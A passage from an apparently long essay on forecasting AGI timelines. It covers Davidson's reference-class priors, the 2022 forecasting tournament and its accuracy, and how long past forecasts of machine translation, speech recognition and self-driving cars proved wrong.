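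He also defined trials by the computation used to build the largest AI systems. An OpenAI analysis of image classification suggested that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more computation, so he counted each 20% increase in computation as one trial. Another version used estimates of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years, or that evolution needed to produce the brain. His central estimate using computation was a 15% chance by 2036.

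Davidson combined these results by giving 30% weight each to the versions based on years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he chose these weights by intuition. He then adjusted them according to how likely AGI by 2020 had been under each version. The adjustment changes little, since the original weights already give about 8% (0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%), which is his overall central estimate for 2036. His low and high estimates for that year are 1% and 18%. For 2100, he gives 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

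It is too early to score Davidson's forecast of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but one of its inputs has already proved too low. His central case had spending on computation for the largest systems rising to $1 billion by 2036 and then levelling off. Sarma and colleagues put the largest training runs of early 2026 at between $100 million and $1 billion, so spending is running years ahead of that assumption. This would raise the isolated forecaster's estimate, while the additional years without AGI would lower it. Davidson found that ruling out AGI before the end of 2028 roughly halves the central estimate for 2036.

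### Objections from the reviewers

Davidson sent the report to outside academics, including Alan Hájek, the philosopher of the reference class problem, and Robin Hanson. He published the reviews with his replies. Reviewers suggested many other reference classes, such as:

- ancient ambitions, including immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead, and flight to the moon
- hard business problems
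- the time between the conception of a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing

Davidson's formula shows how much the choice of reference class could matter. Computers took about a century from Babbage to Turing, and a class of similar inventions would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/100, which gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036. If ancient ambitions typically take 2,000 years, the chance by 2036 is 0.8%. AGI plausibly belongs to both classes, since people imagined artificial minds long before they had computers.

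Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins with the point that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, so that a reader who trusts the mathematics can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, the reader has to dig for the assumptions. This is a fair warning about Davidson's forecast, because the derivation is short and uncontroversial, and nearly all the disagreement is about the choice of reference classes.

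The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both say 50% for heads, though the first knows much more about the coin. Halpern would instead use a set of weighted probabilities, and he asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his range.

Davidson replied with an example of what this could change. In it, paying for AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not paying is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted forecasts put AGI far away and one puts it near. Paying is worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not paying, so someone who maximises the average will not pay. Halpern's rule instead minimises the worst regret, meaning the gap between what one gets and the best one could have had. The worst regret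 from paying is 1 and the worst from not paying is 2, so his rule favours paying, even though the forecasts are the same.

Halpern also doubted that a fixed chance per trial fits a project that advances in steps. If AGI requires three breakthroughs, the chance of reaching it in a given year should change after each one. Davidson had tested a model with several steps and found that after a few decades its chance of success in the next trial was within a factor of two of the original model's. But this holds only because the model assumes no knowledge of how many steps remain. A forecaster who follows speech recognition, translation and driving has some evidence about how many remain.

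A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the idea of a first trial because no clear event marks when people began trying to build AGI. Davidson had varied the starting year. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%. He also tried starting dates as early as 5000 BC, and his low estimates hardly changed, because he gives little weight to years of slow technological progress. The starting year therefore matters less than the commenter supposed. The commenter also doubted that a first trial has any sensible probability, which is harder to answer, and Davidson responds only by looking at other projects.

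### Driverless cars in a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, though accounts of the tournament differ on the split. Over four months the participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and wrote up their reasons. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

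One question asked when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The median superforecaster answered 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median expert answered 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The nine AI specialists who answered also gave 2046.

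One team supported a later date with the example of driverless cars, where, it wrote, "the first ~90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work". It warned that an ordinary forecast might therefore underestimate the work remaining. This is a precise form of the analogy argument, and it gives a very different forecast from the extrapolation argument. Suppose researchers have solved 90% of a problem in ten years. At a constant pace, they need about one more year. If those ten years covered only 10% of the work, they need another ninety, unless they do more work each year.

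The same team also listed reasons to expect AGI sooner, including machine learning's recent record of reaching milestones earlier than forecast. Some other teams cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, including Ray Kurzweil's. One included Davidson's estimates of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100 among the views it had consulted. The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts remained 14 years apart even with all these reference classes available.

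Superforecasters' answers also changed with the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that AI cheap enough to substitute fully for human labour, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. Yet their median date for the four-part system was 2060. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a system could pass all four tests without being able to replace most workers. But the survey answers were also inconsistent. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within fifty years, while only about 26% gave it a probability of at least 50% by 2070.

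### How accurate were they?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They included questions about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

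| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but this doesn't show that the analogy with driverless cars caused the error. The team made that comparison on the question about the four-part system, and we can't tell from the record of its reasons how much any member relied on it. Testing the effect would require comparing the benchmark forecasts of people who reasoned from driverless cars with those of people who didn't. The results do show that participants could discuss many reasons for delay, and consult many past cases, and still greatly underestimate progress over the following three years.

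Superforecasters were not worse overall. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than members of the public. However, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the extended trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

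The same participants were too optimistic about clean energy. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. Someone in 2022 who believed that new technologies usually arrive late would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI benchmarks. Hydrogen and AI were both promising technologies, and knowing that would not have helped a forecaster predict which would be late.

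Sarma and colleagues describe similar evidence on AI, from an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but by the second year they had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped the researchers correct their forecasts, at least over periods of a year or two.

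### The record of past AGI forecasts

The tournament teams that cited decades of wrong predictions were using earlier forecasts of AGI as their reference class. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such forecasts by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year it was. The 2023 survey of AI researchers fits this pattern, with a median of 2047, 24 years away. But the median answer to the same question had been 2060 a year earlier, so the researchers were not simply repeating a usual estimate.

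This record doesn't by itself justify the decades that people who make the analogy argument want to add to present forecasts. If researchers would say "about twenty years" whether AGI was near or far, their answer carries almost no information about the date, so forecasters should give it little weight rather than move to a later date. Adding decades makes sense only if the error has a consistent size, and nobody can measure that size for AGI until it arrives.

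The RAND review offers little direct guidance on choosing among classes. Sarma and colleagues consider AGI unprecedented and historical analogies of limited value for predicting it, but they value Davidson's method as a check because models built on the details of AI may all share the same mistakes. They also say his central estimates run from the middle of this century to as early as the 2030s, but he gives only a 20% chance by 2100, so his median date must be later than that. Language models drafted most of the review's text before researchers checked it, and the researchers seem to have missed this error.

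Their more practical proposal is to build up a class of forecasts that people can score, by holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to twenty-four months away. Later forecasts could then give more weight to people and methods with good records. They warn that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. The 2022 tournament gives this worry some support, since participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. Its next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

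## Why did speech recognition and machine translation take decades?

Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, and Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated automatic translation in 1954. By the end of the 1960s, influential scientists had dismissed both subfields as a poor use of money. Microsoft claimed to have matched people at speech recognition in 2016 and at translation in 2018, each 64 years after the first demonstration. Other researchers disputed both claims. Depending on which reasonable definition of success is used, the two subfields either succeeded decades earlier or still haven't succeeded.

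### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules. *Electronic Translation* (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954) explains how the rules worked. *Gyeneral mayor* is Russian for "major general", so the two words have to change places in English. The Georgetown linguists gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. When the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. A similar rule translated *o* as "of" or "about" depending on the code of the word before it.

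Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in important subject areas of several languages. He thought that translating scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules. According to a newspaper report that John Hutchins (1994) reprinted, an IBM director said the company would now design a computer specially for translation, which should be ready within three to five years.

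The demonstration was weak evidence for these dates. The linguists had written out Russian sentences and then worked out which codes would turn them into correct English. Their success showed that six rules could fit sentences chosen in advance, but gave little idea of how many rules the rest of Russian would need. Hutchins notes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004) that it still raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

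### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, made the best-known argument against those expectations. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses an invented passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and is very happy to find it. One sentence reads "The box was in the pen."

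"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages use different words for the two. In a passage about a toy box in a pen, a reader picks the enclosure at once because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The passage doesn't give these sizes, so the reader must already know them.

Bar-Hillel then considered two possible solutions. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a computer could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. His colleagues suggested giving the computer that knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would not be enough, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that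 a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for machines to do the same.

Bar-Hillel accepted that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But if they turned up at all, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified translator's would need a person to correct the machine's output. He favoured that arrangement, and thought researchers were delaying useful, partly automated translation by waiting for a fully automatic kind.

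Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of the problem solved. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if each word had two on average. A program that settled all but four words, with three options left for each, would cut the number to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. That would remove nearly all the possible renderings, but the reader would still have four undecided words in one sentence. Bar-Hillel called this way of judging progress the "80% fallacy" and expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%. The forecasting team that cited driverless cars in the 2022 tournament made the same argument. Two years after his warning, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

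He was right that the problem would outlast the 1960s and that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply this knowledge fact by fact. Language models absorbed much of it by training on text, and they now translate the passage about John correctly. The passage is a poor test of this knowledge, though, because linguists have discussed it for over sixty years and the models' training data probably includes some of those discussions.

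*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts, images and recordings in 109 languages that leading systems translate badly. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with the feminine word *sestry*, though only men can hold a men's record. Any of these models could presumably answer correctly if asked who holds men's records, so they more likely failed to use this fact than lacked it. The collection contains only hard cases, so it can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

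### The ALPAC report

In 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for three government agencies that had funded machine translation and related research for about a decade, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the subject. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, defines machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human help. The committee found that nobody had done this for general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

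Its evidence was mostly practical:

- After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had tried to produce useful translations in 1962 and had needed human editors. The result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.
- People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.
- The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for machine translation with human editing, against $33 for outside translators.
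- Translators were plentiful. The government employment service had about 500 on its books who wanted work, and no requests for a full-time one.

ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Air Force system's list of seeds includes wheat, peas and "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both. Choosing the right meaning takes the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had described, in this case that a bow is not a plant. The committee noted that the 1954 output was more readable than these later samples, and explained that the early text had been simple or specially selected.

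American funding for machine translation collapsed after the ALPAC report. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial support for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". In a shorter history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins puts the gap at about a decade, with a revival in the 1980s. The committee had not wanted all research on language to stop. In a statement published with the report, Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, compared with the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related subjects. But the money he recommended was meant for basic research, and the committee saw no prospect of practical machine translation.

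The first useful products were narrow. From 1977 Canada's weather service used Météo, a system from the University of Montreal, to translate its bulletins from English into French. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering free translation of web pages. The translations were rough but often good enough to show what a page was about.

### From digits to dictation

Bell Labs' 1952 machine, Audrey, recognised the digits from zero to nine with 97–99% accuracy when one man spoke them with pauses and the engineers had adjusted the circuits to his voice. These restrictions made the high score possible. A recogniser for ordinary speech has to cope with many speakers, thousands of words, and people who run their words together.

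In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" (summarised in Furui, 2015), Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. A general speech recogniser would therefore need intelligence and knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's. Pierce called the research deceptive and a waste of money. Bell Labs stopped its own work, and several years later Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it.

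Pierce, writing about speech recognition, and Bar-Hillel, writing about translation, both thought that a task which looks narrow can't be done well without something like general intelligence. But speech recognisers became useful long before any machine could hold a conversation. If Pierce and Bar-Hillel had been right, both technologies would have arrived at about the same time as AGI, and their slow progress would have been strong evidence about when to expect it.

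The American defence research agency, now called DARPA, took the opposite view from Pierce. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech from several speakers by 1976, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target by misunderstanding only about 5%. It achieved this by searching a network of all the sentences its grammar allowed, and the grammar covered only requests to look up documents. Researchers disagreed about how much this proved. DARPA let the programme end and returned to speech in the 1980s.

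DARPA had asked for systems that could understand speech. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, distinguishes understanding speech, which means answering the question or carrying out the command, from transcribing it, which means turning it into text without regard to meaning. The paper expresses doubt that transcription is possible without some understanding, much as Pierce had. Later researchers mostly measured transcription, and systems could transcribe speech before they could understand it.

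*A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), also from Bell Labs, dates the first useful applications to the late 1970s. By 1990 companies were selling equipment that recognised digits from any caller over the telephone, or several thousand words spoken one at a time by a speaker it had been trained on. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a dictation program that let users speak continuously. But Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, still found recognisers significantly worse than people, with accuracy that could fall severely even in minor noise.

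### A plateau, and a tie with the transcribers

Researchers measure transcription by word error rate. They compare the system's output with a correct transcript and count the words it replaced, left out or added:

word error rate = (replaced + left out + added) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the speaker says "the box was in the pen" and the system writes "the fox was in pen today". It has replaced "box", left out a "the" and added "today", which is three errors in six words, or a word error rate of 50%. The measure treats all words alike, so "the box was not in the pen" has one error and a rate of 17%, even though it reverses the meaning.

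The standard test for conversational speech recognition used recordings from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between American strangers. By IBM's account, its recogniser had an error rate of 43% on such speech in 1995. IBM had reduced that to 15% by 2004, but the field then made little progress until neural networks replaced the older models around 2011. IBM reached 8% in 2015.

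In October 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft claimed parity with people. They paid professional transcribers to type out the same test recordings, and compared the error rates:

| Test recordings | Microsoft's transcribers | Microsoft's system, 2016 | IBM's transcribers | IBM's system, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (Switchboard) | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Friends and family (CallHome) | 11.3% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 10.3% |

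IBM's figures come from Saon and colleagues, who repeated the human test a few months later with several transcribers and an extra check of their work, and used the best result. On the CallHome recordings of calls between friends and family, their figure for human error was little more than half of Microsoft's. Both teams used the same recordings, so the measured human error rate depended on how carefully the transcribers worked. IBM's team also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings. A system could do well on those speakers partly because it had been trained on their voices. The CallHome result, where the human error rate was 3.5 points lower than the system's, is probably a better guide to how recognisers handled unfamiliar speakers in 2017.

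### Parity in translation, one sentence at a time

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had scored single sentences without knowing which ones humans had translated, and the scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the same translations. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, which was not a significant difference. When judging the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. Some errors show up only across sentences, such as a company whose name changes halfway through an article. The translators found the human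 versions more fluent in both conditions.

Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test. Half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, people were significantly better than the machine. The machine therefore matched people only on single sentences, when the judges weren't professional translators and the test included easier text.

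### Where translation stands

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds the field's main yearly contest. In 2025 its organisers chose documents they expected to be hard for machines, and used only text originally written in the source language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional judges put human translations in the top group, whose entries were too close to separate, for only six of the fifteen language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in fourteen of the pairs.

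The judges' scores depend heavily on how carefully they read. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest, whose judges had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage. Thirteen professional linguists with no time limit spent over six minutes on each passage and found about seven times as many errors. In a weighted count of errors, where lower is better, the best machine scored 8.2 and the human translator 9.4. Yet the linguists' overall ratings for accuracy and fluency were 83.9 out of 100 for both. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy but still trail them in fluency. Their study covers one language pair, in which machines are strong.

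The 2026 contest was harder in new ways. The organisers' plans (WMT, 2026) included instructions on formality, lists of required terms, web and software formats, and the slang and stretched-out spellings of social media. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, recalculated the scores from the published judgements. This time people translating from scratch came first, whether every passage or every document counted equally. People who corrected a machine's draft came eighth by passage and second by document. Software documents contained up to 37 passages each while spoken documents had only one, so the two methods give very different weight to speech. Human entries appeared in only six of the sixteen language pairs that *In the Blind* studied.

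In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model acting as judge ranked corrected machine drafts first or second in every language pair they entered, and translations written from scratch about thirteenth on average. The paper suggests that the model may penalise the freer choices of someone who starts from a blank page. Human judges disagreed with the model about the from-scratch translations, which is a reason to distrust claims of parity based on automatic judging.

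The 2026 models are stronger than the 2025 models, so people probably retook first place because the contest now tests more of what a professional does.

### Where speech recognition stands

The best speech recognisers make very few errors on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which topped a public leaderboard in July 2025, gets about 1.6% of words wrong on audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings. In NVIDIA's tests with added noise, it got about 10% of words wrong when the noise was as loud as the reader and 31% when the noise was roughly three times as powerful.

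Accents raise error rates too. Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans, and in 2020 reported average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In 2023 Sanabria and colleagues recorded conversations between friends with many accents of English. The best model they tried got 19.7% of the words wrong, compared with 2.7% on American speakers reading aloud. Some of that gap comes from the difference between conversation and reading, but this doesn't explain the gap in the American study, where both groups were giving interviews.

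Many speech recognisers for rarely recorded languages are new. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. A transcript with 10% of its characters wrong still needs correcting. If the errors were random, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), but real errors cluster, so fewer words are affected.

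Speech also remains difficult for translation systems. In the 2026 contest, people translating from scratch scored 83.4 on spoken documents and 83.8 on everything else. *In the Blind* entered machine translations chosen from several models by automatic scores, and these scored 69.2 and 80.2 on the same passages. The strongest models did better than this entry overall, but they also lost points on documents that came with video or images.

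### What caused the delay?

Early researchers worked with inadequate memory and slow storage, as Hutchins points out in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (1995), and linguists could offer little help because most of them neglected grammar and ignored meaning. The IBM 701 needed six or seven seconds to translate a sentence, with a dictionary of 250 words. Data was also scarce. In the 1960s a keyboard operator usually had to type a text onto punched cards or tape before a computer could use it, so nobody could have assembled the millions of translated sentences that later systems learned from.

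Data still matters. Current models share much the same design and run on ample computing power, yet they do worse in languages with little text or few recordings. *In the Blind* reports that one model it tested, when asked to translate a film transcript into Kazakh, produced fluent Russian. Three automatic quality measures all rated the Russian above a correct Kazakh translation.

Hand-written rules were another cause. Linguists had to foresee every case, and each new rule could interfere with earlier ones. Later systems learned from examples, first with statistics and then with neural networks. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of learning methods and how much from a lack of data. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) criticises the "overestimation of statistics", and statistical translation would probably have failed with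 the computers and texts available then. Speech researchers had adopted statistical methods by the 1970s but still needed about twenty years to produce continuous dictation, so learning methods alone did not remove the delay.

Funding cuts probably delayed progress by years, not decades. The ALPAC report mainly affected the United States, and researchers in Canada, Europe and the Soviet Union carried on. None of these places had a good general translator by the 1980s, which suggests that more American funding in the 1970s would have run into the same shortage of data and computing power. Bell Labs' pause in speech research lasted only a few years.

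Changing goals also lengthened the measured delay, but without slowing anyone's work. Dostert forecast translation in some important subject areas. Bar-Hillel argued about translation as good as a qualified translator's, and ALPAC measured progress against text as good as an American scientist's. By 2018 the debate was about translating whole articles, and by 2026 contestants also had to handle slang, video and formatting instructions. In speech recognition, the goal moved from digits to dictation to telephone calls, and then to noisy rooms and accents that the early tests had left out.

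### How long was the delay?

The length of the delay depends on which of these goals counts as the finish.

| Finishing line | Translation, from 1954 | Speech recognition, from 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for a narrow task | 1977: 23 years | late 1970s: about 26 years |
| Anyone can use it on ordinary text or speech, with many errors | 1997: 43 years | 1997: 45 years |
| Researchers claim human parity on a standard test | 2018: 64 years | 2016: 64 years |
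| As good as professionals across most kinds of material | not by 2026: over 72 years | not by 2025: over 73 years |

The choice of milestone matters to anyone who uses these delays to correct a forecast of AGI. Dostert's longer estimate for machine translation was five years. The first narrow use took 4.6 times as long, and a forecaster who applied that ratio to a forecast of AGI in ten years would get 46 years. Measuring to free web translation gives a ratio of 8.6 and a forecast of 86 years, and measuring to the 2018 parity claim gives 12.8 and 128 years.

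Dostert had promised machine translation only in "important functional areas of several languages", so the fairest comparison is with the first useful systems of the late 1970s. Météo handled one subject and one pair of languages, less than he had promised, so his forecast was off by a factor of about five or a little more. Counting to 2018 would judge him by a goal he never set. DARPA's 1971 target for speech recognition specified the vocabulary, error rate and deadline, and it was met on time.

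## Why did self-driving cars take so long?

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a van that could drive itself slowly. Forty years later, robotaxis, which have nobody at the wheel, serve 15 American metropolitan areas. Yet in November 2026 California banned the leading company's cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering roadworks. Engineers spent about half of those forty years trying to build a vehicle that could get through ordinary traffic at all. By around 2010 they had vehicles that could manage many trips, and since then they have mostly worked on the situations those vehicles couldn't handle.

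### From a van to a taxi

In 1995 one of Carnegie Mellon's later vehicles steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. They steered for the other 50 miles or so.

DARPA, the agency that had funded speech recognition, later held contests for self-driving vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert with nobody on board, but no entrant travelled eight miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town on a closed air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other cars, and six finished.

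Google hired engineers from the best teams and started its own project in 2009. The team's first target was to drive ten 100-mile routes without a human taking over, and it met that target in 2010. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. A year later Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public there.

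Company leaders had promised more than this, and sooner:

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Public driverless rides began in one area after eight years |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
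| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened night-time rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small pilot in Austin in 2025 |

Brin was wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Musk expected a million robotaxis within two years, and almost seven years later the Associated Press (2026) reported that Tesla was still testing in only a few American cities. An argument by analogy that corrects AGI forecasts by "the usual error" would therefore give very different dates depending on whose prediction it used. All five predictions came from people with products to sell or investors to please.

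### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with no self-driving product to sell, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him, so he made similar bets about a dozen times. He put the probability at 60% that April, but lowered it to 50–60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bet because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified by the deadline.

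Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject, but only an hour or two on the forecast. Looking back in 2023, he thought the evidence available in 2016 justified 30–40%. He thought 10% was too low, and about as unreasonable as 60%, because companies by then had the technology and the permits to launch, and the date of the tenth city depended on many chance events, including a pandemic that hurt the taxi business.

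He also denied that experts had been wildly optimistic. Most people he knew in technology thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He argued that high valuations didn't show that anyone expected success by 2023, because investors could reasonably put billions into a project with a modest chance of success. The only other evidence of over-optimism he saw was vague headlines and Musk's statements.

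Christiano's account is too generous to the industry, since the table shows that Google, Ford, Lyft and General Motors all promised dates. But it is a fair warning against treating a company's promise as the opinion of its field. His evidence comes from a small circle, and anyone who accepted his bet was bound to be a sceptic. The analogy argument's first premise, that goals arrived later than *researchers* predicted, is weaker for driving than the headlines suggest.

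Christiano drew several lessons from losing:

- The gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much larger than one would guess from scores on academic benchmarks. He had made similar mistakes about machine learning before he worked in it.
- Sceptical priors deserve somewhat more trust. He called this a small change, because an event with even odds fails half the time, and his other predictions about AI had missed about equally often in both directions.
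- Driving may not be an easy problem that AI should solve before harder ones. People evolved to perceive the world and react quickly, so what feels easy to them may be hard to build.
- Other jobs won't necessarily need the reliability that driving does. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, while a programmer can test code before using it.

He then applied the experience to AI. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thought he should have given robotaxis about the same chance of arriving by 2023. The people building self-driving cars had thought 30% was too high for robotaxis, while the AGI researchers he respected most thought it was too low for AI.

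### When robotaxis reached ten cities

When a reader asked for a new forecast, Christiano gave a median of about two and a half years, or around the end of January 2026, for the public to be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. His median was three and a half years if the service also had to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to judge from that how stable his estimates were.

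Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), it let invited riders into its cars in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Stricter definitions give later dates:

| What counts | Tenth city | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any metropolitan area with public riders, including by invitation | Four cities opened together | 24 February 2026 |
| The main city must be among the fifty largest | Nashville, by invitation | April 2026 |
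| Anyone with the app can ride | Houston | 20 August 2026 at the latest |

The second row uses Nashville instead of Orlando, which is not one of the fifty largest cities. For the third row, Waymo opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando in April (*Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026), in Nashville in June (Waymo, 2026), and in Dallas and Houston in August.

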